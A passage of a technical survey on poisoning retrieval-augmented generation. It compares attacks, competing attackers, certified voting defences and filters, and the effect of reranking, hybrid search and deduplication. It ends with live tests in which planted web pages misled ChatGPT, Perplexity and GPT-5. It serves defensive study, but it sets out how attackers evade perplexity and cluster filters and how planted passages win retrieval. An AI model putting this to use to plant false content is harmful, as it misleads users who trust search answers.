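By this formula, a 70-billion-parameter model shifts only about 19% less than one with 8 billion. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1 8B shifted ten times as much as Llama 3.1 70B (0.075 against 0.0074). The Llama value is far below the 0.12 the curve predicts. Both values nearly match the change in each model's average answer, where shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out, so the tenfold gap may not fairly measure how resistant each model is to changing its answer.

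*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested conflicts between sources in two different languages and sorted the questions by whether the model could answer correctly from memory in each language. When the question was in the language of the first source, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 66% of the time if its memory was right in both languages and 50% if it was wrong in both. When the question was in the language of the second source, the rates were 29% and 12%. Accuracy was 16 or 17 points higher with correct memory, but it differed by about 37 points depending on the language of the question. A passage can gain a large advantage by resembling the question, regardless of how plausible its claim is.

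None of these experiments directly varies the relevance of the conflicting passages. GroupQA keeps only the paragraph that best matches the question from each page, so all its passages are fairly relevant. The benchmark's results for larger k are the best evidence here that irrelevant passages have little effect on the answer.

Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage had influenced its answer most, then removed the passages one by one to check. The model was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine passages. An operator who suspects an attack therefore can't rely on the model to identify the passage responsible.

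### Attackers with different false answers

Besides genuine evidence, an attacker may face rivals who want a different false answer, especially on questions about elections, products or share prices. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested seven attacks against one another on 100 Natural Questions queries. Each attacker planted five passages per question without knowing about the others, and the retriever returned five in total.

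With two attackers, there are ten planted passages for five places, so the retriever returns almost no clean passages and the attackers mostly displace each other. The table gives four of the pairings. "Places" is the average number of each attacker's passages among the five retrieved, and the success rates are ranges over four small open models.

| Attacker with fewer places | Places | Success | Attacker with more places | Places | Success |
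|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 1.3 | 42–56% | CorpusPoison | 3.7 | 23–34% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 1.8 | 42–67% | CorpusPoison | 3.2 | 23–49% |
| AdvDecoding | 1.6 | 35–54% | CorpusPoison | 3.4 | 22–42% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 1.5 | 30–48% | PoisonedRAG, white-box | 3.4 | 47–64% |

CorpusPoison is an older attack designed only for retrieval, to which the experimenters added a false answer. It supplied about two-thirds or more of the context in each of its three pairings in the table, yet the attack with fewer passages always had the higher success rate on all four models. This is the clearest evidence against a simple majority rule, because nearly all the context was planted and each attack promoted its own answer. The paper's text says CorpusPoison outperformed these three attacks under competition, but it did so only in retrieval.

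In the last row, both attacks use the same kind of persuasive text, and the one with more passages won on all four models. So the number of passages seems to decide the outcome when they are about equally persuasive.

The success rates in a pairing can add up to more than 100%, because a reply that names both false answers counts as a success for both attackers. When AdvDecoding, which produces readable text, competed with white-box *PoisonedRAG* on Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 52% and 70%, so at least 22% of the replies named both false answers. A user who reads such a reply might believe neither answer.

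The experimenters also tested the effect of content separately from retrieval. They took the best single passage from each of six attacks and put it directly into the retrieved results. Success ranged from 39% for CorpusPoison to 74% for GASLITE, with black-box *PoisonedRAG* at 61%. GASLITE's passages are closely tuned for retrieval. Each attack had one passage, so the differences came from the text. The six rates add up to 337%, so they can't be shares of a total in which only one attack could succeed on each question.

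### How competition changes the number needed

In a longer simulation, each round had a random number of attackers, from two to all seven. Black-box *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 74% of questions when it was the only attack, but won 8% of its rounds against rivals. The white-box version fell from 84% to 12%. GASLITE did best against rivals, falling from 87% to 58%, because its passages usually took all the places in the retrieved results.

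The drop was about as large for more capable models. Black-box *PoisonedRAG* fell from 63% to 8% with GPT-4o, from 91% to 12% with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 86% to 12% with DeepSeek-R1. The experimenters also varied the wording of each question, since real rivals would probably target the same subject without using identical wording. In that test, white-box *PoisonedRAG* fell from 87% to 7%.

Planting more passages doesn't necessarily restore an attack's success. In experiments where every attacker planted the same number of passages, from one to five, only GASLITE did better with more. Suppose one attacker wants the *Lord of the Rings* question answered "Gandalf" and another wants "Saruman". If each plants one passage and both rank in the top five, both false answers reach the model. If each plants five and the Saruman passages score higher, they fill the whole context and the Gandalf attacker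 has no chance of success.

Weaker attacks can win more often when k, the number of passages retrieved, is larger. When the system retrieved ten passages instead of five, black-box *PoisonedRAG* won 14% of its rounds instead of 8%, while GASLITE's win rate fell from 58% to 48%. With five planted passages, GASLITE could fill at most half of the ten places.

An attacker who can see a rival's passages may also do better by planting second. ContentPoison, one of the weaker attacks, succeeded on 10% of questions when it and CorpusPoison planted passages at the same time, on none when it planted first, and on 40% when it planted second. The number of passages an attacker needs can therefore change after planting if a rival responds.

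When the context contains three or more answers, one can be the most common without having a majority. If two of five retrieved passages supported Gandalf, one supported Saruman, one supported Sauron and one gave no answer, Gandalf would lead with two of the five. Systems that count votes among passages, as some defences do, need a rule for whether such a lead is enough.

Competing attackers hinder each other, but this doesn't necessarily protect the user. When the two versions of *PoisonedRAG* competed on Llama 3 8B, the white-box version succeeded on 62% of questions and the black-box version on 30%. Between 62% and 92% of replies therefore contained at least one false answer, depending on how many named both targets, compared with 84% for the white-box attack alone.

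## Defences that guarantee an answer against a set number of planted passages

A planted passage can outweigh several true ones only if the model reads them together. If the model instead answers from each retrieved passage separately and the system counts the answers, each passage contributes one answer, however persuasive it is. This fixes w at 1 in the persuasive-weight condition, so the result depends only on how many passages support each answer. RobustRAG, a defence introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is built on this principle.

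### The vote margin

Suppose a system retrieves k = 10 passages for a multiple-choice question. The model sees the question ten times, each time with one of the passages, and the system returns the most common answer. Passages without an answer don't count. Let d be the right answer's lead over the runner-up before the attack, and m the number of planted passages that reach the top ten.

Each planted passage can reduce the lead in two ways. It takes one of the ten places, which pushes out a genuine passage that may have supported the right answer. It also adds a vote for the runner-up. The lead after the attack is therefore at least d − 2m, and the right answer wins as long as

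2m < d.

This holds whatever the planted passages contain, wherever they rank and however much the attacker knows about the system.

For the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, suppose six of the ten passages give the answer "Sauron", one gives "Saruman" and three give no answer. "Sauron" leads by five votes, so it is guaranteed to win against two planted passages but not three.

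| Planted passages | Votes for Sauron, at worst | Votes for Saruman, at worst | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | Sauron |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Sauron |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Sauron |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Saruman |

An attacker who wanted "Gandalf" would start with no votes and could only tie with three passages.

Xiang and colleagues use a slightly more precise test. Because added passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, the researchers count only the k − m genuine passages that would remain and require a lead of more than m votes among them. If the three passages without an answer ranked eighth to tenth, three planted passages would displace only those, and Sauron would win by six votes to four. The simpler rule is exact for an attacker who can rewrite existing passages, because that attacker chooses which votes to remove.

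With k = 10, the winning answer can lead by at most ten votes, so no vote can guarantee an answer against more than four planted passages. The model can also answer from small groups of passages, which gives it more evidence for each answer but leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three give four votes, which can guarantee an answer against only one planted passage.

### Combining answers in free text

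Counting is harder when the replies are sentences. "Sauron" and "The villain is the Dark Lord Sauron" should count as the same answer, but a simple vote would treat them as different. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each reply, counts each keyword at most once per reply and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages in its prompt.

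With the standard settings at k = 10, a keyword has to appear in at least a fifth of the replies that give an answer. If all ten replies give an answer, the threshold is two, so a single planted passage can't get "Gandalf" past it. If only five do, the threshold falls to one, and a single planted passage is enough.

A second version combines the replies while the model is writing them. At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's estimates. No probability exceeds one, so m planted passages can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most m. If one token's total from the genuine passages is more than m above every other token's, it will still be the highest after the planted passages are counted. This version preserves more of a long answer, but it needs the model's probabilities at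 every step. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many requests.

### Certified accuracy

An attack success rate covers only the passages that someone tried, and better-written ones might succeed more often. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker plants, up to a fixed number of passages. When the system answers a multiple-choice question by vote, the experimenter only has to check the winning margin to certify the answer.

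For keywords, the check sorts the words into those that will always survive, those that never will, and those whose survival the attacker can decide. The model answers from every possible combination of surviving words, and the question counts as a success only if all the answers are correct. If the attacker can decide the survival of more than about 15 words, there are too many combinations to try and the question counts as a failure. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

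Xiang and colleagues tested their defence against one planted passage, using 100 questions per set and the top ten passages from Google Search. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% for three models. The defence lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy without an attack from 79% to 78%.

The table gives results for free-text answers with the keyword version. In the two "attacked" columns, the attacker planted a single passage with its false claims repeated ten times to strengthen the attack.

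| Questions and model | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, attacked | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | 69% | 16% | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, Llama-2-7B | 61% | 9% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 | 65% | 52% | 56% | 52% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 57% | 33% | 56% | 55% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 59% | 52% | 54% | 53% | 37% |

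In these five cases, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 14–80% to 5–15%. Certified accuracy is 14 to 34 percentage points below the accuracy measured under attack. The defence answered the questions in that gap correctly under this attack but could not guarantee those answers. A stronger attack might succeed on them, or the check might be too cautious.

The certified rate for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA is 71% with multiple choice and 38% with free text. Both versions use the same questions, so much of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of matching free-text replies. Giving the model options also makes the questions easier.

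The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. Xiang and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the right answer, so a certified reply could mention the false answer too.

Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG loses little accuracy on question answering when there is no attack. The results for their two smaller models fit this, but GPT-3.5, whose results are in an appendix, lost 9 points on RealtimeQA. The loss was larger on longer texts. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, the keyword version of RobustRAG reduced the quality score from 78 to 65 out of 100. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

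Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises. It was still above 50% on multiple choice with three planted passages out of ten, but zero on free text with five. It is also lower if the attacker can rewrite existing passages. Mistral-7B's certified accuracy on multiple choice was 71% with one added passage and 59% with one rewritten passage.

This check needs clean passages and the right answer, so an operator can't run it on a question a user has just asked. Certified accuracy measures only how often the guarantee holds on a test set.

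### Whether enough passages contain the answer

A defence that takes a vote among the retrieved passages needs genuine passages that support the right answer. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) ran three sets of questions through Google and checked how many of the retrieved passages contained the right answer word for word. On average, 31% did for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three passages out of ten.

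If three passages support the right answer and the rest give no answer, the right answer leads by three votes, and the vote still returns it after one passage is planted. If only two passages support it, this holds only when neither ranks tenth, because the planted passage would push out the tenth passage.

At these rates, it would also be difficult to outvote the five passages of the default *PoisonedRAG* attack. If 31% of genuine passages contain the answer, it takes 17 genuine passages to produce more than five correct votes, so k has to be at least 22. At 19%, k has to be at least 32. Each further planted passage would require another three to five genuine ones. The real numbers are probably higher, because lower-ranked passages are less likely to contain the answer.

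Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They consider the problem solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone.

One planted passage can defeat RobustRAG in practice. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG against several attacks, including CorruptRAG with one passage per question. CorruptRAG succeeded on 20% to 74% of questions across three open models and three question sets. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers only certified questions, but they show how many questions can fall outside it.

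All three models did worst on HotpotQA, where the attack succeeded on 51% to 74% of questions. A likely reason is that a genuine passage read alone often covers only half of a HotpotQA question, while the planted passage supplies a complete answer. Xiang and colleagues limited their work to questions that one passage can answer and suggested splitting harder questions into parts.

Answering from each passage separately should protect against *InceptionRAG*, because its two planted passages produce the false answer only when the model combines them. Larger groups would let the model combine genuine facts again, but they could also put the two planted passages together.

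### Selecting passages that agree

Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG to keep more information than keywords do. The model again answers from each passage separately, and the system discards any "I don't know" replies. A smaller language model then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system selects the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked passages if sets tie in size. Finally, the model answers the question using all the selected passages together.

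In the Sauron example, the six passages that support Sauron form one consistent set. The two planted passages naming Gandalf form another, and the defence uses the larger set.

If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would remove every planted passage whenever fewer than half of the relevant passages were planted. The proof assumes that genuine answers all agree and that every planted answer contradicts them.

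For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result. If planted passages make up at most a fifth of the total and the checker's errors are independent and rare enough, the chance that any planted passage survives shrinks towards zero as k grows. However, the theorem also requires false contradictions between genuine answers to become rarer as k grows. Their rate must be below about 6% with eight genuine passages and below about 3% with 16. The theorem gives no probability for a particular k, so Shen and colleagues ran simulations with a 5% rate of false contradictions. The method worked with up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of 20.

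The table shows accuracy with GPT-4o mini at k = 10, with one passage of false claims in first or tenth place.

| System | RealtimeQA, clean | RealtimeQA, planted 1st | RealtimeQA, planted 10th | Natural Questions, clean | Natural Questions, planted 1st | Natural Questions, planted 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 45% | 55% | 67% | 59% | 64% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 67% | 68% | 60% | 58% | 59% |
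| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 66% | 64% | 66% |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lost at most 1 point, while RobustRAG lost 6. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, RobustRAG lost 10 points without an attack, more than expected from Xiang and colleagues' own results. On TriviaQA, both defences scored 60% when the planted passage came first.

Shen and colleagues also planted up to four passages out of ten, all at the bottom of the list and containing instructions instead of false claims. With four planted passages, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. The test was easier than a real search because they had replaced every passage that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that had it.

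Reading the selected passages together introduces a risk that RobustRAG avoids. An attacker could write a passage that leads to a harmless answer when read alone but a false one when read with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such passages. They did test another way to get past the checker, using a planted passage that leads to an answer like "Sauron or Gandalf", which rarely counts as contradicting "Sauron". When placed first, this passage survived 72% of the time instead of 61%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the answer that the other passages supported.

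For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two passages from the top 50, favouring higher-ranked passages, and look for agreement among the 20 answers. This helps if attackers struggle to rank highly, as they may in web search, but less in vector search, where passages that repeat the question rank near the top.

With Shen and colleagues' default weights, one planted passage in first place carries about a tenth of the total weight. Their formula guarantees a probability of about 98% that at least half the samples are clean. This falls to about 62% with planted passages in the top two places, and to about 3% with planted passages in the top three. The real probabilities are higher because the formula is conservative, but retrieving 50 passages still doesn't protect the system against many planted ones at the top.

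### Guarantees about something other than the answer

Some later defences prove a different kind of result. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible subset of n passages from the k retrieved and represent each subset as a vector. They select the subset at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of all subsets. If m passages are planted, most subsets are clean when

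C(k − m, n) > ½ C(k, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 10 and pairs of passages there are 45 subsets. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. With subsets of three, the limit drops to one planted passage.

The theorem limits how far planted passages can move the combined vector. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and even a small movement could change the answer. Tan and colleagues' argument that the selected subset is clean uses a separability assumption, although they say they don't assume a strict separation between clean and planted vectors. In their test on MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages planted, accuracy was 71% and the attack's success rate was 1%.

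A proof can also depend on conditions that practical settings don't meet. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for robust retrieval, but no combination of settings in one of its tables meets that condition. The defence may still work in those settings, but without a guarantee.

### Filters that remove similar passages

TrustRAG instead tries to delete planted passages before the model answers. It groups the retrieved passages by the similarity of their vectors and removes any group whose vectors are suspiciously close together. It then uses the model's own knowledge to resolve conflicts among the remaining passages. It does not guarantee an answer against any set number of planted passages.

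TrustRAG's filter works well against attacks that leave the pattern it detects. In Jung and colleagues' tests, *PoisonedRAG* with ten planted passages per question succeeded on 6% to 14% of questions against TrustRAG. It succeeded on 41% to 53% against RobustRAG, because the planted passages made up at least half of the retrieved passages.

But Shen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that planted passages form a separate cluster, since attackers want them to resemble genuine ones. *RAGSentinel* (2026), another consensus defence, objects more broadly to filters based only on surface features of the text, because the attacker controls those features. The CamoDocs attack was designed to exploit this weakness. When Jung and colleagues spread out the vectors of their planted passages, the attack's success rate against TrustRAG on HotpotQA rose from 11.5% to 28.7%.

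The filter also removes genuine passages. Jung and colleagues measured this effect without an attack, using Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that the model can't know from training.

| System | NeoQA accuracy | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| RAG with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |

TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved passages on NeoQA and 13% on HotpotQA. Changing its similarity threshold still left accuracy on NeoQA between 4% and 13%.

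The loss on HotpotQA looks mild because the model could answer many of the questions from memory. Retrieval raised accuracy there by 11.9 points, and TrustRAG kept only 6.5 of them, or 55%. On NeoQA it kept about 10% of the gain from retrieval. Jung and colleagues have some incentive to emphasise this loss, since TrustRAG was the strongest defence against their attack. Still, the comparison with no retrieval is fair, and it would be useful in tests of other defences.

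CorruptRAG's success rate against TrustRAG on HotpotQA fell from 30% with one planted passage to 8% with ten, because larger sets are easier to detect. But when the defence is a vote, each extra planted passage that is retrieved helps the attacker. An operator might therefore filter first and vote afterwards, and Xiang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of planted passages before RobustRAG combines the answers. The filter would have to keep genuine passages, though, because each one it removes could have been a vote for the right answer.

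## Whether benchmark budgets hold in production search

A deployed search system usually does more than retrieve k passages and give them to a model, even without a defence against poisoning. The table lists seven common additions and how each should affect the number of planted passages an attacker needs.

| Addition | What it does | Should it raise the number needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Changes the user's question before the search | Yes, if the planted passages depend on exact wording |
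| Keyword and vector search combined | Merges two rankings into one | Yes, for passages that rank well in only one of them |
| Reranking | Reorders the retriever's candidates with a second model | Only if the second model scores planted passages lower |
| Duplicate removal | Keeps one copy of repeated text | Yes, if it treats the planted passages as copies |
| Source ranking | Favours established or trusted sites | Not directly, since the attacker needs a better site more than extra passages |
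| Spam filtering | Drops text that looks unnatural or manipulative | Yes, in proportion to the share of planted passages it catches |
| Access control | Searches only the documents a user may read | Yes, if the targeted users can read different documents |

Researchers have tested several of these additions, but rarely together. The evidence on source ranking is limited, and none of the experiments covered here includes access control.

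### Query rewriting

A system may rewrite a question to correct its spelling, or to replace "he" with the person's name in a follow-up question. The planted passages may then match the rewritten question less closely than the attacker intended.

To test paraphrasing, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the target questions and left the planted passages unchanged. The table gives the success rates and the average number of planted passages among the five retrieved.

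| Question set and attack | Success, original | Success, paraphrased | Planted passages, original | Planted passages, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, black-box | 97% | 87% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Natural Questions, white-box | 97% | 93% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 99% | 93% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 94% | 86% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| MS MARCO, black-box | 91% | 79% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
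| MS MARCO, white-box | 90% | 81% | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The success rate fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. Five planted passages were still enough to reach 75% in all six cases, but they reached 90% in only two. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned as many planted passages as before, so the drop must have come from the model's replies. The model may have worded some answers differently, and substring matching can count those as failures.

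An attacker who plants five passages can still succeed if some of them aren't retrieved. Even on MS MARCO, the worst case, most of the context was still planted after the question was paraphrased. An attacker who plants only one passage depends on that passage being retrieved, which may be why CorruptRAG's template version lost 18 points on MS MARCO when the question changed.

Paraphrasing the question has less effect on an attack that wasn't written for one exact question. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the questions in their tests of MIRAGE, in which the attacker plants one document without knowing what users will ask. The fact-level attack's success rate on all 1,000 BioASQ questions fell only from 59.3% to 55.8%.

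*Confundo* (2026) reports that even slight rephrasing halves the effectiveness of existing attacks, a much larger effect than any in Zou and colleagues' results. The size of the effect evidently depends on the attack and the documents, so the drop from 97% to 87% is a poor general estimate of query rewriting's effect.

### Keyword and vector search combined

Hybrid systems run a keyword search and a vector search, then merge the results. A common way to merge them is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and uses only the ranks. A passage's combined score is

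1/(c + rank in the keyword list) + 1/(c + rank in the vector list),

where c is a constant and a passage missing from a list gets nothing for it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), for example, sets c to 60 and merges the top 100 passages from each list.

With these settings, a planted passage that ranks first in the vector list but does not appear in the keyword list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A clean passage that ranks 30th in both lists scores 2/90, or about 0.022, and outranks it. Any clean passage that ranks 61st or better in both lists outscores the planted passage, because 2/(60 + r) is greater than 1/61 for any rank r below 62.

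Combined search should therefore be a strong barrier to text that an attacker has tuned only for a vector retriever. In *Semantic Chameleon*, a simple mix of BM25 and vector search blocked every gradient-guided attack, which used the retriever's parameters to tune a pair of planted documents. Planting more documents of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because they would all have ranked poorly in the keyword search.

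A *PoisonedRAG* passage doesn't have this weakness. It contains the whole question, so it should rank near the top of both lists, and a passage ranked first in both gets the highest possible score, 2/61. MIRAGE also puts likely questions in its text. Chen and colleagues tested MIRAGE with vector search alone, with reciprocal rank fusion and with a reranker, each time with one planted document and k = 5. Each table cell gives the percentage of trials in which the document reached the top five, the success rate in those trials, and the product of the two.

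| Retrieval setting | Fact-level attack | Document-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 75.7 × 78.3 → 59.3% | 40.2 × 46.8 → 18.8% |
| Vector and keyword search | 73.8 × 77.1 → 56.9% | 38.4 × 44.3 → 17.0% |
| Vector search, then reranking | 72.6 × 78.0 → 56.6% | 37.4 × 46.3 → 17.3% |

Neither addition lowered the overall success rate by as much as 3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. An attacker using MIRAGE would not need to plant more documents to overcome either one. But the attack's designers ran the test themselves, on one fairly small corpus with one reranker, and didn't test the two additions together.

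### Reranking and realistic indexing

A reranker usually processes the question and a passage together instead of encoding them separately. This is slower but more accurate, so a system might retrieve 50 candidates, rerank them and give the model the top five. Reranking can help or hurt the attacker, because it can move either a genuine or a planted passage from 30th place into the top five. Since a reranker scores relevance, not truth, a false passage that directly answers the question should rank high.

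Attack experiments have often skipped the reranker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), which studies injected instructions, notes this gap in earlier work of its kind. It starts with ten retrieved documents, the last of which is the attacker's. It reorders all ten to test whether position matters, then cuts the list to five to measure how much less effective the attack is when the reranker can exclude a document. It also tests the attack with re-indexed retrieval, because a frozen context leaves the altered document in the place it had before the attacker changed it, whereas a real search engine would have to find the altered version again.

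In sharp contrast to the MIRAGE test, *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks become far less effective once a system splits documents into blocks and reranks the results. The paper attributes this to attackers writing the whole document to match the question, while the retriever and reranker score its blocks one at a time.

*Confundo* also reports that splitting documents weakens existing attacks. In its tests, they worked only when documents were too short to be split, as they are in the usual datasets. Splitting breaks up the planted text and makes the pieces harder to retrieve. These tests are much stronger than Pereira and colleagues' comparison of two similar block sizes.

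These results may be compatible with the MIRAGE figures, since Chen and colleagues changed how the system ranked documents, not the documents themselves. If so, splitting documents weakens attacks more than reranking does. Splitting should affect very short texts the least. A *PoisonedRAG* passage easily fits in a 100-word block, so it would probably survive intact if it were published as its own page. If it were inserted into the middle of an existing article, it would share a block with genuine sentences that could weaken its match with the query or contradict its claim.

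*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* presents an attack that accounts for both block boundaries and the reranker, and reports substantially higher success rates than existing attacks achieve in the same pipelines. So a realistic pipeline can defeat passages written for a simpler one, but it protects less against an attacker who plans for it.

An operator can go further and train the reranker to recognise planted text. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The RAG Paradox*, designed the PARADOX attack that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, and also a defence against it. For each training question, they gave a reranker a genuine document, an irrelevant one and a poisoned version of the genuine one. Training penalised the reranker by

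0.6 × max(0, s_poisoned − s_genuine) + 0.4 × max(0, s_irrelevant − s_genuine),

where s is the score it gives each document. The penalty is zero when the genuine document scores at least as high as both of the others.

The attack poisons copies of randomly chosen documents and adds them to the corpus, without targeting particular questions. This lowered accuracy by about 2 to 21 points, depending on the retriever and dataset. Accuracy held up consistently when the trained reranker chose five passages from 50. But the reranker's poisoned training examples came from the same method as the attack, so it might do much worse against passages written another way.

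### Duplicate removal

Zou and colleagues tried filtering out exact copies, but this made no difference to the attack's success because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently. The filter deleted texts with matching hashes, and a text's hash changes if even one character changes.

Near-duplicate removal looks for texts that are similar but not identical. If it treated five planted passages as versions of one text, it would keep one and replace the other four with clean passages. The attack would then work about as well as it does with a single planted passage. For Llama-3-8B, that would mean a success rate of 60% to 64% instead of more than 90%, going by the replication in *Prevented is Not Protected*. Planting ten more passages of the same kind wouldn't help, because the filter would delete those too.

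Whether a filter would actually merge the five depends on how it measures similarity. One method compares short sequences of words. Suppose two planted passages begin with the same ten-word question and continue with 30 words that have no three-word sequence in common. Each passage contains 38 sequences of three words, and the two share the eight that lie within the question. Their overlap is

8 / (38 + 38 − 8) ≈ 12%.

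A filter that deletes texts that overlap by 80% or more would catch five lightly edited copies of one false article, but not five separately written statements of the same claim.

A filter that compares vectors would probably find the five passages much more alike, since they have the same subject and the same answer. But genuine passages that agree with one another also look alike, and results for TrustRAG's cluster filter have already shown how harmful it can be to delete them. If four news sites carry the same agency report of the correct answer, duplicate removal turns four genuine passages into one. Fewer passages might then contradict the planted ones.

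No published test appears to measure how near-duplicate removal affects the *PoisonedRAG* passages. Such a test would need to count the planted passages that remain for each question and the genuine passages that the filter also deletes.

A filter that removes duplicate passages would not weaken attacks that plant only one. It could weaken *InceptionRAG*, which needs both of its passages to complete a chain of reasoning. But the two passages make different claims, so the filter would have to be quite loose to treat one as a copy of the other.

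### Source ranking, spam filtering and access control

A search engine can favour sites with a good reputation, so one page on a respected site could help an attacker more than many on an unknown one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that trust-based filtering would make their poisoned documents less likely to be retrieved, but they don't measure by how much.

If a page gets past source ranking, the model may not detect that the source is doubtful. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, using two MIRAGE documents on a website they had set up to look like a small news outlet. They added the page's address to the search pool themselves, so the demonstration did not test whether a search engine would have found it.

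One planted document gave a false legal basis for some US sanctions, and GPT-5 repeated it, citing the staged site alongside established sources. The other concerned a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported five injured passengers, but the planted page claimed that nobody on board was hurt and that two pedestrians were. GPT-5 noted the conflict but favoured the planted version, suggesting that the other reports might be early accounts. The attack's designers chose both examples, so these results don't show how often the attack succeeds.

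More evidence has been published on spam filters, and most of it is discouraging for operators. One common filter uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity filter strict enough to catch most of their planted passages also flagged a large share of clean ones. MIRAGE documents had a median log-perplexity of about 1.0, similar to ordinary documents. The median was close to 5.0 for GCG, an older attack that produces garbled text.

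Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o mini detector caught 86.4% of the documents from the corpus poisoning attack, which has similar garbled text, but only 1.1% of those from their adapted version of *PoisonedRAG*. If a filter catches a share q of planted passages, the attacker has to plant

5 / (1 − q)

for an average of five to survive. That comes to about 37 passages for the garbled text, but hardly more than five for *PoisonedRAG*. A filter of this kind would make the attacker write fluent text, which a language model does easily, without adding much to the number of passages.

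Access control matters mainly inside organisations. A system that checks permissions searches only the documents the person asking is allowed to read. A false travel policy in one team's folder could affect only that team's answers. To reach the whole company, the attacker would have to plant it in a shared folder or put a copy in each team's folder. One passage per question might still be enough for each user, but the total would grow with the number of separate folders.

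### Contested questions and empty subjects

These additions all act on the attacker's passages. Those passages compete with genuine text, and the amount of it varies enormously between subjects. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) measured how much this matters for retrieval. The paper covers injected instructions, but its retrieval results also apply to false claims.

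Chang and colleagues used 11 standard search collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and up to 100 questions from each. For each question they planted one text and checked whether it reached the top five. Text that they hadn't adapted for retrieval never did on any collection, because it was a general instruction that didn't mention the subject of the question. Zou and colleagues' false text was about that subject, and it alone took about 2.4 of the five places on Natural Questions.

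Adding a few words chosen to match the question put the planted text in the top five for nearly every question on seven of the collections. Collection size had no visible relation to the result. Success depended on how similar the question was to the fifth-best clean document, which the planted text has to beat. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 for questions where the planted text reached the top five and 0.82 where it didn't. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, it averaged only about 0.64, and the planted text always reached the top five.

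In the extreme case, almost nothing has been written about the question. The fifth-best clean document is then barely relevant, so nearly any page on the subject will be retrieved. No other retrieved passage gives a different answer, so the attacker needs only one planted passage.

Adding genuine text also makes the model harder to mislead. Chen and colleagues increased the number of documents stating the correct answer from one to five, while keeping a single planted document. MIRAGE's reported success rate fell from 78.3% to 63.0% for the fact-level attack and from 46.8% to 37.6% for the document-level attack. The retriever also returned the planted document for fewer questions. The reported rates appear to exclude this effect, so the overall drop in success was larger.

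### Tests on public AI search

Choi and colleagues compared these two kinds of subject on live systems. They invented several people, published pages about them on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and confirmed that ChatGPT and Perplexity answered questions about them correctly. They then published poisoned versions of the pages. They also published poisoned pages about rare species, which already had genuine pages. They prompted both systems to compare sources, explain contradictions and prioritize reliable sources.

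| Subject | System | Poisoned page retrieved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
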